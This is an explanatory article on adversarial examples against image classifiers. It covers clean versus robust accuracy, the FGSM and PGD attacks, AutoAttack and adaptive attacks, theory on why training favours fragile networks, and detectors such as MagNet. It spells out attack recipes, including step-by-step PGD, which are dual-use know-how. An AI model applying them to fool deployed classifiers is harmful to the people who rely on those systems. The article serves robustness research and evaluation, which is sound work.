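# Can defences trained only on clean data withstand unknown attacks? Adversarial training and the gap to clean accuracy

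## Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and the gaps between them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels one of them a yield sign. Some defences learn only from clean inputs, which no attacker has altered. Their designers hope that a good enough model of ordinary data can detect or undo an attack. Adversarial training instead alters the training images with attacks while the model is learning, but keeps their correct labels. A defended model is less accurate on attacked inputs than on clean ones,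 and it may also be less accurate on clean inputs than an undefended model.

### Classifiers, training and loss

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers most often use to compare defences, the inputs are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for each of ten labels, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck", and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters, and a neural network can have millions of them. Training is the search for good values of these parameters.

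That search needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Standard training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over a large set of clean, labelled images is low.

A low loss on the training images is worth little unless it carries over to new ones, so the theory treats each image and its label as a random draw from one source, the training distribution. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the aim of standard training as finding the parameters θ that minimise E[L(θ, x, y)], the expected loss L on a random image x with label y. The trained model is then tested on new images from the same distribution. Goodfellow,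 McDaniel and Papernot point out that this set-up does not account for someone who deliberately picks test inputs the model handles badly.

### How small changes add up

By 2004 researchers had described how spammers got past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and ran an optimisation routine to find the smallest change that would make the network give that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that were hard to see. With such changes, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

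Chance could not explain why adversarial images fooled classifiers. In a test of six handwritten-digit classifiers, images built to fool one model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87%. The effect persisted when the other network had been trained on different images. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits barely readable left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

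Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model. Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, as in an ordinary image file. An attacker now moves every value by 8/255, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each move takes only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, off the score. But all 3,072 moves push the same way:

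3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored +0.5, and so counted as a cat, now scores −0.46. No pixel value has changed by more than about 3% of its range, which a viewer would hardly notice. Random noise is a poor attack because most of its changes cancel out. If the attacker had chosen the directions by coin toss, the typical shift would have been about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attack's.

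In general the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change per value, m the average size of a weight and n the number of values. For a fixed weight size it grows with the size of the input, while the largest change to any one value stays put. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. (They allowed a change of 0.25 per value, a generous limit that still leaves black-and-white digits readable.)

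A neural network has no single list of weights, so they used the gradient instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value once, by ε, in that direction. The method reliably fooled a wide variety of models, though more non-linear types, such as radial basis function networks, were significantly less vulnerable. They took the success of such a simple method as evidence that neural networks behave too linearly.

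That inference has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its assumption that a network behaves linearly around a given image. The study found that a clean image and its attacked copy lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above still shows that many invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not establish why deep networks are vulnerable.

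### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could replace the cat with a picture of a ship, and "ship" would then be the correct answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model that states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends.

For images, the limit on change is normally a perturbation budget ε, together with a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Some work counts altered pixels instead. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, lets the attacker alter 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image when it tests robust models. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, which researchers chose so that no permitted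 change should alter the true label. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so a robust accuracy means little without its norm and budget.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A common workaround is to train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the transfer between models that Szegedy and colleagues observed. Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, also lists a gray-box category for partial knowledge. Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting because secrecy is weak protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a threat model should at least grant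 the attacker the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it.

The most common white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small gradient steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one large one. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and +ε.
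2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, leaving the model's parameters alone.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Steps 2 to 4 in one line, with Π for the projection and xₜ for the image after t steps:

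xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

More steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% with a one-step attack, 50.0% with 7-step PGD, and 45.8% with 20-step PGD. The network was the same each time, so at most one of these three figures can be its accuracy under attack at that budget.

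### Two accuracies, and why one is only an upper bound

For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the definitions are:

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and δ is the attacker's change. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave the input unchanged.

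Robust accuracy is hard to compute because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly for every allowed change. With whole pixel steps, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, so the number of possible images has well over 3,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact figure is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, even for neural networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that survive it. An image that the attack breaks is certainly vulnerable, but one that survives may still be vulnerable to a change the attack missed. Any robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

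The bound can be very loose. A badly chosen step size weakens PGD. PGD can also stall on a very confident model, because the cross-entropy loss is so flat that the computed gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had vanished almost everywhere for this reason. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again.

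Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to cause an error. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 of the models.

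RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. AutoAttack pushed nearly all the image models without adversarial training in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) below 10% accuracy, so that paper used a milder attack for its comparison. Shortening AutoAttack also changes the results slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB from it and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its figures came out about half a point above the leaderboard's.

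AutoAttack is the same for every model, and a defence can defeat it without being robust. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built adaptive attacks for thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although the inventors had already run adaptive tests on nearly all of them. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the image make the gradient change too erratically to guide an attack. On RobustBench, a model with this defence has 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.4% after a longer search with two of the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy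 to 0.16% on a different model with the same defence.

For this reason, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from the leaderboard if they have zero gradients, random components, or an optimisation loop that runs on each input. Many defences that clean up an image before classifying it have at least one of these features, so an AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence of their robustness.

### The two gaps

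The gap under attack compares a model with itself. The clean-accuracy cost compares two models, neither of them under attack:

gap under attack = clean accuracy of a model − robust accuracy of the same model

clean-accuracy cost = clean accuracy of a standard model − clean accuracy of the robust model

One of the strongest CIFAR-10 models, a large network named MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a gap of 18.3 points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with standard ones, reports that the best standard model reaches 99.5% on clean images, 5.9 points more than MeanSparse. The table compares MeanSparse with two other models from the leaderboard and an imaginary classifier that labels every image "cat", all at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

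| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gap under attack | Clean-accuracy shortfall from 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.8 | 4.7 |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 | 12.4 |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 18.3 | 5.9 |
| Always answers "cat" | 10% | 10% | 0 | 89.5 |

The bottom row shows why a small gap is not worth pursuing for its own sake. A classifier that ignores its input has a gap of zero, because no attack can change its answer, but it is useless. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD ended up like this, giving one fixed answer.

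The top row shows how much the measured loss in clean accuracy depends on the reference network. An ordinary standard network scores 4.7 points below the best one. Measured against that ordinary network, the MeanSparse model loses 1.2 points instead of 5.9, but this comparison understates the loss because the robust model is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. A fair reference would share the robust model's design and training data, but often nobody has trained one.

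The measured gap under attack is a lower bound, because it depends on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack could reduce further. The loss of clean accuracy doesn't have this problem, since both of its terms come from running models on a test set. The MeanSparse model, for example, contains a component that suppresses small variations inside the network and also interferes with gradients. RobustBench records that an attack that uses a smooth approximation of that component to compute gradients lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, which widens the gap to at least 20.5 points. The leaderboard ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, so a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) ranks first, with 73.71%.

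Part of a gap that size may be unavoidable. In the same study, people correctly labelled about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the study attributed most of their errors to images that no longer fit their original label. If that is correct, the 8/255 budget is slightly too large, and a perfect classifier would also score around 90% on this test.

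## The argument that training on clean inputs leaves attacks unknown to the model

A standard model that labels about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly can fall to zero under attack, and a common explanation is that it has never met an attacked image. That explanation is too quick. The model has never met the clean test images either, and it gets most of them right. A full argument has to say what sets attacked inputs apart from new clean ones, and it needs four premises:

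1. Standard training constrains a model only where clean data fall.
2. Attacked inputs almost never fall there.
3. What the model does with attacked inputs therefore depends on the habits of the training method.
4. Those habits favour fragile solutions, which a small change to the input can overturn.

If all four premises hold, a model trained only on clean inputs fails under attack. The argument depends mostly on the last premise.

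A neural network usually has far more parameters than it needs to fit its training images, so many different parameter settings fit those images equally well. Training nevertheless tends to end at settings of a particular kind. Researchers call this habit the implicit bias of the training method. They usually describe it favourably because it helps explain why networks do well on new clean images.

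Goodfellow and Papernot gave an early version of the first two premises in their 2017 blog post *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* They wrote that resisting adversarial examples requires good outputs for every possible input, while most models work well on only a tiny share of the inputs they might receive.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out a defence against unknown attacks. The theorem holds that no learning algorithm beats any other on new inputs when performance is averaged over all possible datasets. If that average were the relevant one, no training method could generalise better than another. But the theorem assumes nothing about the structure of the problem, whereas adversarial examples involve the assumption that a small change leaves the correct label the same. A defender knows this without having seen an attack, so a training method could in principle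 use it.

### What is unknown about an attack

"Unknown" can refer to the attacker's algorithm, the kind of change the attacker makes, or the altered inputs. Papers on defences do not always specify which.

A new attack algorithm matters to a defence trained on the output of an old one. Goodfellow and Papernot compared this to whack-a-mole. A model trained on images from the fast gradient sign method usually resists new images from that method, but an attack that takes many steps still fools it. The algorithm matters much less to a model trained on clean inputs, and one of their thought experiments shows why. Suppose a classifier that reports probabilities is changed to report only its top label. A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient disappears and gradient attacks stop working. Yet the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before.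 The attacker has less information about where those images are, but can recover it by attacking a substitute model. An attack algorithm finds errors that already exist, and none of the four premises depends on whether the defender has seen the algorithm before.

The kind of change matters for the premise about fragile solutions, because a model is fragile or robust only against a stated set of changes, such as all those within an ℓ2 budget. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, use "unseen" partly to mean a new kind of change. They tuned their defence, which restores images before classification, on images from the fast gradient sign method. They then tested it against AutoAttack, which uses different algorithms, and StAdv, which also makes a different kind of change by bending the picture slightly, without respecting any ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget.

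The other three premises are about the altered inputs. They require these inputs to be so improbable under the distribution of clean data that collecting more clean data would not supply them. Absence from the training set is not enough, since every test image is absent from it too.

### Near clean data, but not among it

Whether attacked inputs meet that condition is not obvious, since they look almost the same as clean ones.

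*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated data, which allow the question to be posed exactly. Each input consists of d = 3,072 numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, and the inputs form k = 10 clusters. The cluster centres all lie at distance √d from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another. Each input is one of these centres with random noise of standard deviation 1 added to every number. Five clusters have the label +1 and five have the label −1, much as the ten digits divide into even and odd.

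The noise puts a typical input about √3072 ≈ 55 away from its cluster's centre. The attack in the proofs below has length about √(d/k), here 17.5, so an attacked input is closer to its original than the original is to that centre. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and is only about 1 in each, while the attack lies entirely in one direction. A clean input would end up there about as often as a normal random variable lands 17 standard deviations from its mean, which in practice is never. The premise that attacked inputs do not occur among clean data is therefore correct here, even though they lie very near clean inputs.

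A model trained only on clean inputs can still classify attacked ones correctly. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, compare neural networks with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training input. Suppose the data form tight clusters, with a radius of about 1. In 3,072 dimensions their centres are about 78 apart, so an attacker has to move an input by roughly 39, halfway to another cluster, before the rule changes its answer. The rule uses only clean inputs, but it resists attacks because it leaves a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the clean data and the nearest point where the answer changes. A network trained on the same inputs classifies new clean ones just as well, but a much smaller change to an input is enough to make it give the wrong answer.

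(The nearest-neighbour rule is no remedy for photographs, because the distance between two sets of pixel values is a poor guide to what the pictures show.)

Training without attacked inputs therefore does not determine whether a model can withstand attacks. The argument holds only if training methods tend to produce narrow margins where wide ones are possible.

### Proofs that training prefers fragile networks

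For some simple networks, researchers have proved that they do. The proofs concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds up the outputs of its neurons with further weights vⱼ:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. An earlier theorem describes how such networks behave under gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow classifies every training input correctly, with a low enough loss, it heads towards a network that meets the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

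minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ

Here θ stands for all the parameters and yᵢ for the correct label, +1 or −1. So training tends towards small parameters that put every training input on the correct side with a score of at least 1.

In a linear classifier, an input's distance from the decision boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, so for a given score, smaller weights give a wider margin against attack. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that in a network with a hidden layer, small weights don't guarantee a wide margin and can even conflict with it.

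For data with 100 clusters, 50 for each label, the robust network constructed by Frei and colleagues has one neuron per cluster. Each neuron has weights 4μⱼ/d, where μⱼ is its cluster's centre, and a bias of −2. If an input contains a fraction s of that centre, the neuron outputs max(0, 4s − 2), which is zero unless s is greater than 1/2. Small traces of many other clusters therefore have no effect.

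A fragile network can classify the clean data just as well with two neurons and no biases. One neuron points along the sum of the 50 positive centres and the other along the sum of the 50 negative ones. An attacker starts from a positive centre, subtracts 1% of every positive centre and adds 1% of every negative centre. The 50 subtractions halve the positive neuron's output, and the 50 additions raise the negative neuron's output from zero to the same level, so any further push flips the label. The 100 changes are at right angles to one another, so their combined length is √(d/k), which is √100 × 1%, or one tenth, of the length of a centre.

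Both networks classify every centre correctly, but their parameters differ greatly in size. When d = 3,072 and each network is scaled to score 1 at every centre with the smallest possible sum of squared parameters, that sum is about 200 for the robust network and about 0.5 for the fragile one. A preference for small parameters therefore favours the fragile network here, despite its narrower margin.

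Vardi and colleagues proved a first version of the result for training inputs that all have length √d, where d is the input dimension, and are nearly at right angles to one another. Some network can withstand changes of order √d to each of these inputs, but gradient flow reaches networks whose labels flip under much smaller changes. If there are about as many inputs as dimensions, and the inner products between inputs stay bounded, a change of constant size is enough to flip the label however large d becomes. The proof is seriously limited because it covers only attacks on the training inputs and requires fewer of them than there are dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. In their experiments, though, the same small change still flipped almost every label when there were many more inputs than dimensions.

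Frei and colleagues removed both limits by moving from single points to clusters. Their theorem assumes that:

- the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles, with tighter limits on their overlap as the number of clusters grows;
- the noise around a centre has a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate;
- each label covers at least a fixed fraction of the clusters;
- the training set has at least k ln²(d) inputs, though not an astronomical number;
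- gradient flow on a logistic or exponential loss gets the average training loss below 1/n, where n is the number of training inputs.

Under these conditions the trained network almost certainly classifies new clean inputs correctly, but a change of order √(d/k) flips its classification of almost all of them. The robust network from the example withstands any change up to √d/8. The trained network's width and starting point make no difference, so adding neurons does not help.

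Both proofs use a single attack vector, proportional to the sum of the centres (or of the training inputs, in the earlier proof), each multiplied by its label. The attacker subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. The same vector works on every network this training can produce, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that adversarial examples transfer between models. A defender could also compute it from the clean training data without seeing an attack, so the attack is not unknown in this setting. Training leaves the network vulnerable because resisting the attack does not lower the loss.

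These results leave open what the weights of the trained network look like. Li and colleagues answered this question for ordinary gradient descent, with a finite number of finite-size steps. The weights of every neuron on the positive side approach the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and those on the negative side do the same with the negative centres. Training therefore arrives at the two-neuron network of the example, with many copies of each neuron. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. Clean accuracy comes close to 100%, while robust accuracy is close to zero at a budget of order √(d/k). With 100 clusters, averaging shrinks the change the network tolerates by a factor of about 10.

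The more detailed result needs stricter assumptions. The cluster centres must lie exactly at right angles to each other, the weights must start very small, the learning rate must be tiny, and the output weights vⱼ must stay fixed during training. The dimension d must also be at least of order k¹⁰, which for 100 clusters is 10²⁰, far more dimensions than any image has. Li and colleagues chose these values to simplify the calculation and do not claim they are the tightest possible. Their simulation used 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, well short of the requirement, and still showed the same averaging.

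All three proofs use data in well-separated groups, which photographs may not form. Frei and colleagues chose such data deliberately, because no robust classifier exists when inputs with opposite labels lie close together, and failing to find one would then not show a flaw in the training method. None of the proofs covers the deep networks that classify photographs, so for those networks the evidence for the premise about fragile habits is experimental.

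### Better habits from the same clean images

The premise also has exceptions, and one comes from the same paper as the averaging proof. Li and colleagues label each training input with the number of its cluster instead of +1 or −1. They train a network to predict the cluster, then add up its probabilities for the positive clusters and subtract those for the negative ones. The images are the same as before, and none has been attacked. They prove that each neuron now aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting two-way classifier withstands changes of order √d. No classifier could do better by more than a constant factor, because the distance between clusters is also of order √d.

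Finer labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but can be fooled by a change to the input of order √(d/k). Each of its neurons points along its own centre plus the sum of all centres with the same label. Gradient descent could have reached this network but does not. The robustness therefore also comes from a tendency of the training method, which is helpful in this case.

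They tested the idea on real images by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and the MNIST handwritten digits into even and odd. For each dataset, they trained one network on the two merged labels and another on the original ten. They then combined the ten-way network's scores into a two-way answer to compare the networks on the same task. Under PGD attacks with a range of ℓ2 budgets, the network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

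However, both models in this comparison are fragile. The standard CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy falls to zero under perturbations of 8/255 all train on ten labels. One explanation that fits the theory is that a label such as "dog" still covers many clusters, such as different breeds, poses and backgrounds, and the network can average over them. If so, splitting the labels further might help, but photograph datasets do not come with their clusters identified.

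Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the neuron instead. For an input of length 1, their version of the ReLU multiplies the usual output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights:

output = max(0, w·x) · cosᵖ⁻¹(angle between w and x)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a neuron that points along an average of several centres has a much smaller output. If it averages 50 centres at right angles to each other, its cosine with each is 1/√50, or about 0.14, and squaring that reduces its output to 2% of a ReLU's. A neuron that points along one centre keeps its full output on inputs from that cluster.

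For centres of length 1, they prove that the averaging classifier fails once a change exceeds about 1/√k, which is 0.1 with 100 clusters. The classifier that treats each cluster separately holds out to about 0.71. Their claim that training with p = 3 actually arrives at the second classifier is a conjecture. It rests on an analysis of the early phase of training and on simulations. (The matching conjecture for the ordinary ReLU is the one that Li and colleagues went on to prove in their own setting.)

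When the task was to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, robust accuracy rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary ReLU. The theory does not explain the gain, because the neurons did not learn the individual digits. Min and Vidal suspect that the modified neurons preserve more of the variety among images with the same label. They saw a similar improvement on object photographs that a large pretrained network had converted into features.

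Both exceptions narrow the argument. Certain combinations of network, labels and training procedure produce a fragile model, and a different combination can produce a more robust one from the same clean images. But the largest theoretical gains depend on the data forming tidy clusters, which in one case must also be labelled.

### Large models without adversarial training

Commonly used models are fragile. AutoAttack, for example, reduced the accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10 to zero. Combining several standard models does not make them robust. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their scores. The group resisted weak attacks better than a single network did, but its accuracy also fell to about zero under attacks of size 8/255.

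These models are small by current standards, and models trained on far more clean data might resist attacks better. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions from the web, is a good test because it can classify images from datasets it never trained on. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* tests a defence for CLIP and reports the undefended model's results as a baseline.

 

That 2026 paper reports that plain CLIP averaged 61.4% accuracy on clean images from eight datasets, with a high of 94.0%. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% on all eight under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

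Models that answer questions about pictures also lose accuracy under attack, though to different degrees. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama gave fewer correct answers on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger attack budgets, so the model with the better clean score was not the more robust one.

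Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging figures in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured how often an alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Their fitted line for training data falls from about 36% for the smallest sets to about 23% for the largest, but part of that fall is due to model size, because models trained on more data also tend to be larger. The choice of data also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much data that was less carefully selected.

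The results of this study differ from CLIP's scores of zero because the images were altered in a different way. Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes such as noise, blur, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and artistic renderings of the same objects, and computed none of them from the gradients of the model under test. Models cope better with such changes when trained on more clean data because the changes are then less unfamiliar. A white-box attacker searches for the most damaging change within the budget, and CLIP's enormous training set gave it no protection against that.

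### A claim of robustness by design

Fort and Lakshminarayanan made the most prominent recent attempt to get robustness from clean data by changing the model's design. They used no adversarial training and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the best adversarially trained models of the time. That figure came from 128 test images, on which clean accuracy was about 90%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they reported about 48% robust accuracy, roughly five points above the previous best.

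Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence has two main parts. The first turns each picture into a stack of four copies at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. The network classifies the whole stack at once, an approach inspired by the small movements of the human eye. The second part uses the network's earlier layers, which still carry mostly dog-like features when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car. It combines the predictions of many layers with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers, and finally takes the median or third-highest score for each class instead of the average. This prevents a single very confident layer from dominating the result.

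As another kind of supporting evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images to raise the model's score for a chosen class. The changes looked to a person like features of that class, whereas changes that raise an ordinary network's score look like noise. They proposed that a model that produces recognisable features in this test will usually be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it again. The larger models behind the 72% were not public, so the team started from 61.8% on CIFAR-10. They found that the random alterations made the loss so jagged that gradient steps went in the wrong direction, and that CrossMax also hid useful gradients. As a check, they modified the classifier so that every image had an adversarial example within the allowed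 perturbation, but the original test procedure found one only 60% of the time.

Their own attack dealt with these obstacles one at a time. They computed the changes on a copy of the model that averaged the votes instead of using CrossMax, and applied those changes to the real model. They averaged each gradient over many random draws to cancel out the randomness. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, with each row adding to the PGD attack above it.

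| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Changes computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning of steps and loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures fell to 10.9% and 13.6% when an image counted as broken if either this attack or a second one of similar design succeeded. These figures are small but above the zero of an ordinary network, and they are upper bounds on robustness. The test does not show how far the unreleased 72% model's score would have fallen, though that model uses the same components.

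Fort discovered a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that let the changes grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. The figures above come from the corrected version, in which a separate program checks the finished images against the budget. When Zhang and colleagues magnified their attack's changes, some had a recognisable meaning, including one that switched the model's answer from "cat" to "dog", but others did not seem to. The model was fragile even though its gradients looked meaningful to people, so meaningful-looking gradients are not reliable evidence of robustness.

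## Detectors that learn what clean inputs look like

In the simulated data of Li and colleagues, an attack moves an input about 17 standard deviations in a single direction, where clean inputs almost never fall. A classifier may mislabel that input, but a second program given the exact distribution of clean data could detect it and reject it. Several detectors model clean data and flag inputs that depart from the model, so in principle they can be built without knowledge of the attack. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so a detector for images has to learn an approximation from examples.

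### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built their detector around an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained it on clean images only, to minimise the average squared difference between each image and its copy. Such a network should copy familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. With ae(x) for the copy of an image x, MagNet works as follows:

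1. Compute the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ and reject the image if the error exceeds a threshold.
2. On CIFAR-10, also run the classifier on both x and ae(x), and reject the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much. This catches some attacked images that the autoencoder copies well.
3. If the image passes, give the classifier the copy ae(x) instead of x.

The thresholds come from clean validation images. For the MNIST digits, Meng and Chen let each check reject at most 0.1% of them. For CIFAR-10 they allowed 0.5% for the reconstruction error and 1% for each of two probability checks. The checks are meant for large changes, while the last step, the reformer, should undo small ones. (The reformer is an early form of purification, which later defences perform with much stronger generative models.)

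Meng and Chen tested MagNet on ten attack settings and counted an attacked image as handled if MagNet either rejected it or labelled it correctly. On CIFAR-10 it handled at least 76% of the images in every setting, including 93.7% for an attack that cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST.

All of these attacks targeted the classifier alone. When Meng and Chen attacked the classifier and the reformer together, accuracy fell to zero, and they accepted that MagNet could not withstand an attacker who knew its parameters. They responded by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each input. Images built to fool one reformer rarely fooled another, and accuracy recovered to about 81%. That is roughly the accuracy to expect if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one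 time in eight and the defence gets about 92.5% of the other images right. The random choice gives no protection against an image that can fool all eight.

### Densities, distances and simplified copies

Other detectors use the values inside the classifier. A density detector by Feinman and colleagues compares an input's values in the last hidden layer with those of clean training images that have the label the classifier assigned to the input. It flags the input if few of them lie nearby. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues measures the distance from the input to the nearest class average in each of several layers, relative to the spread of clean images around those averages.

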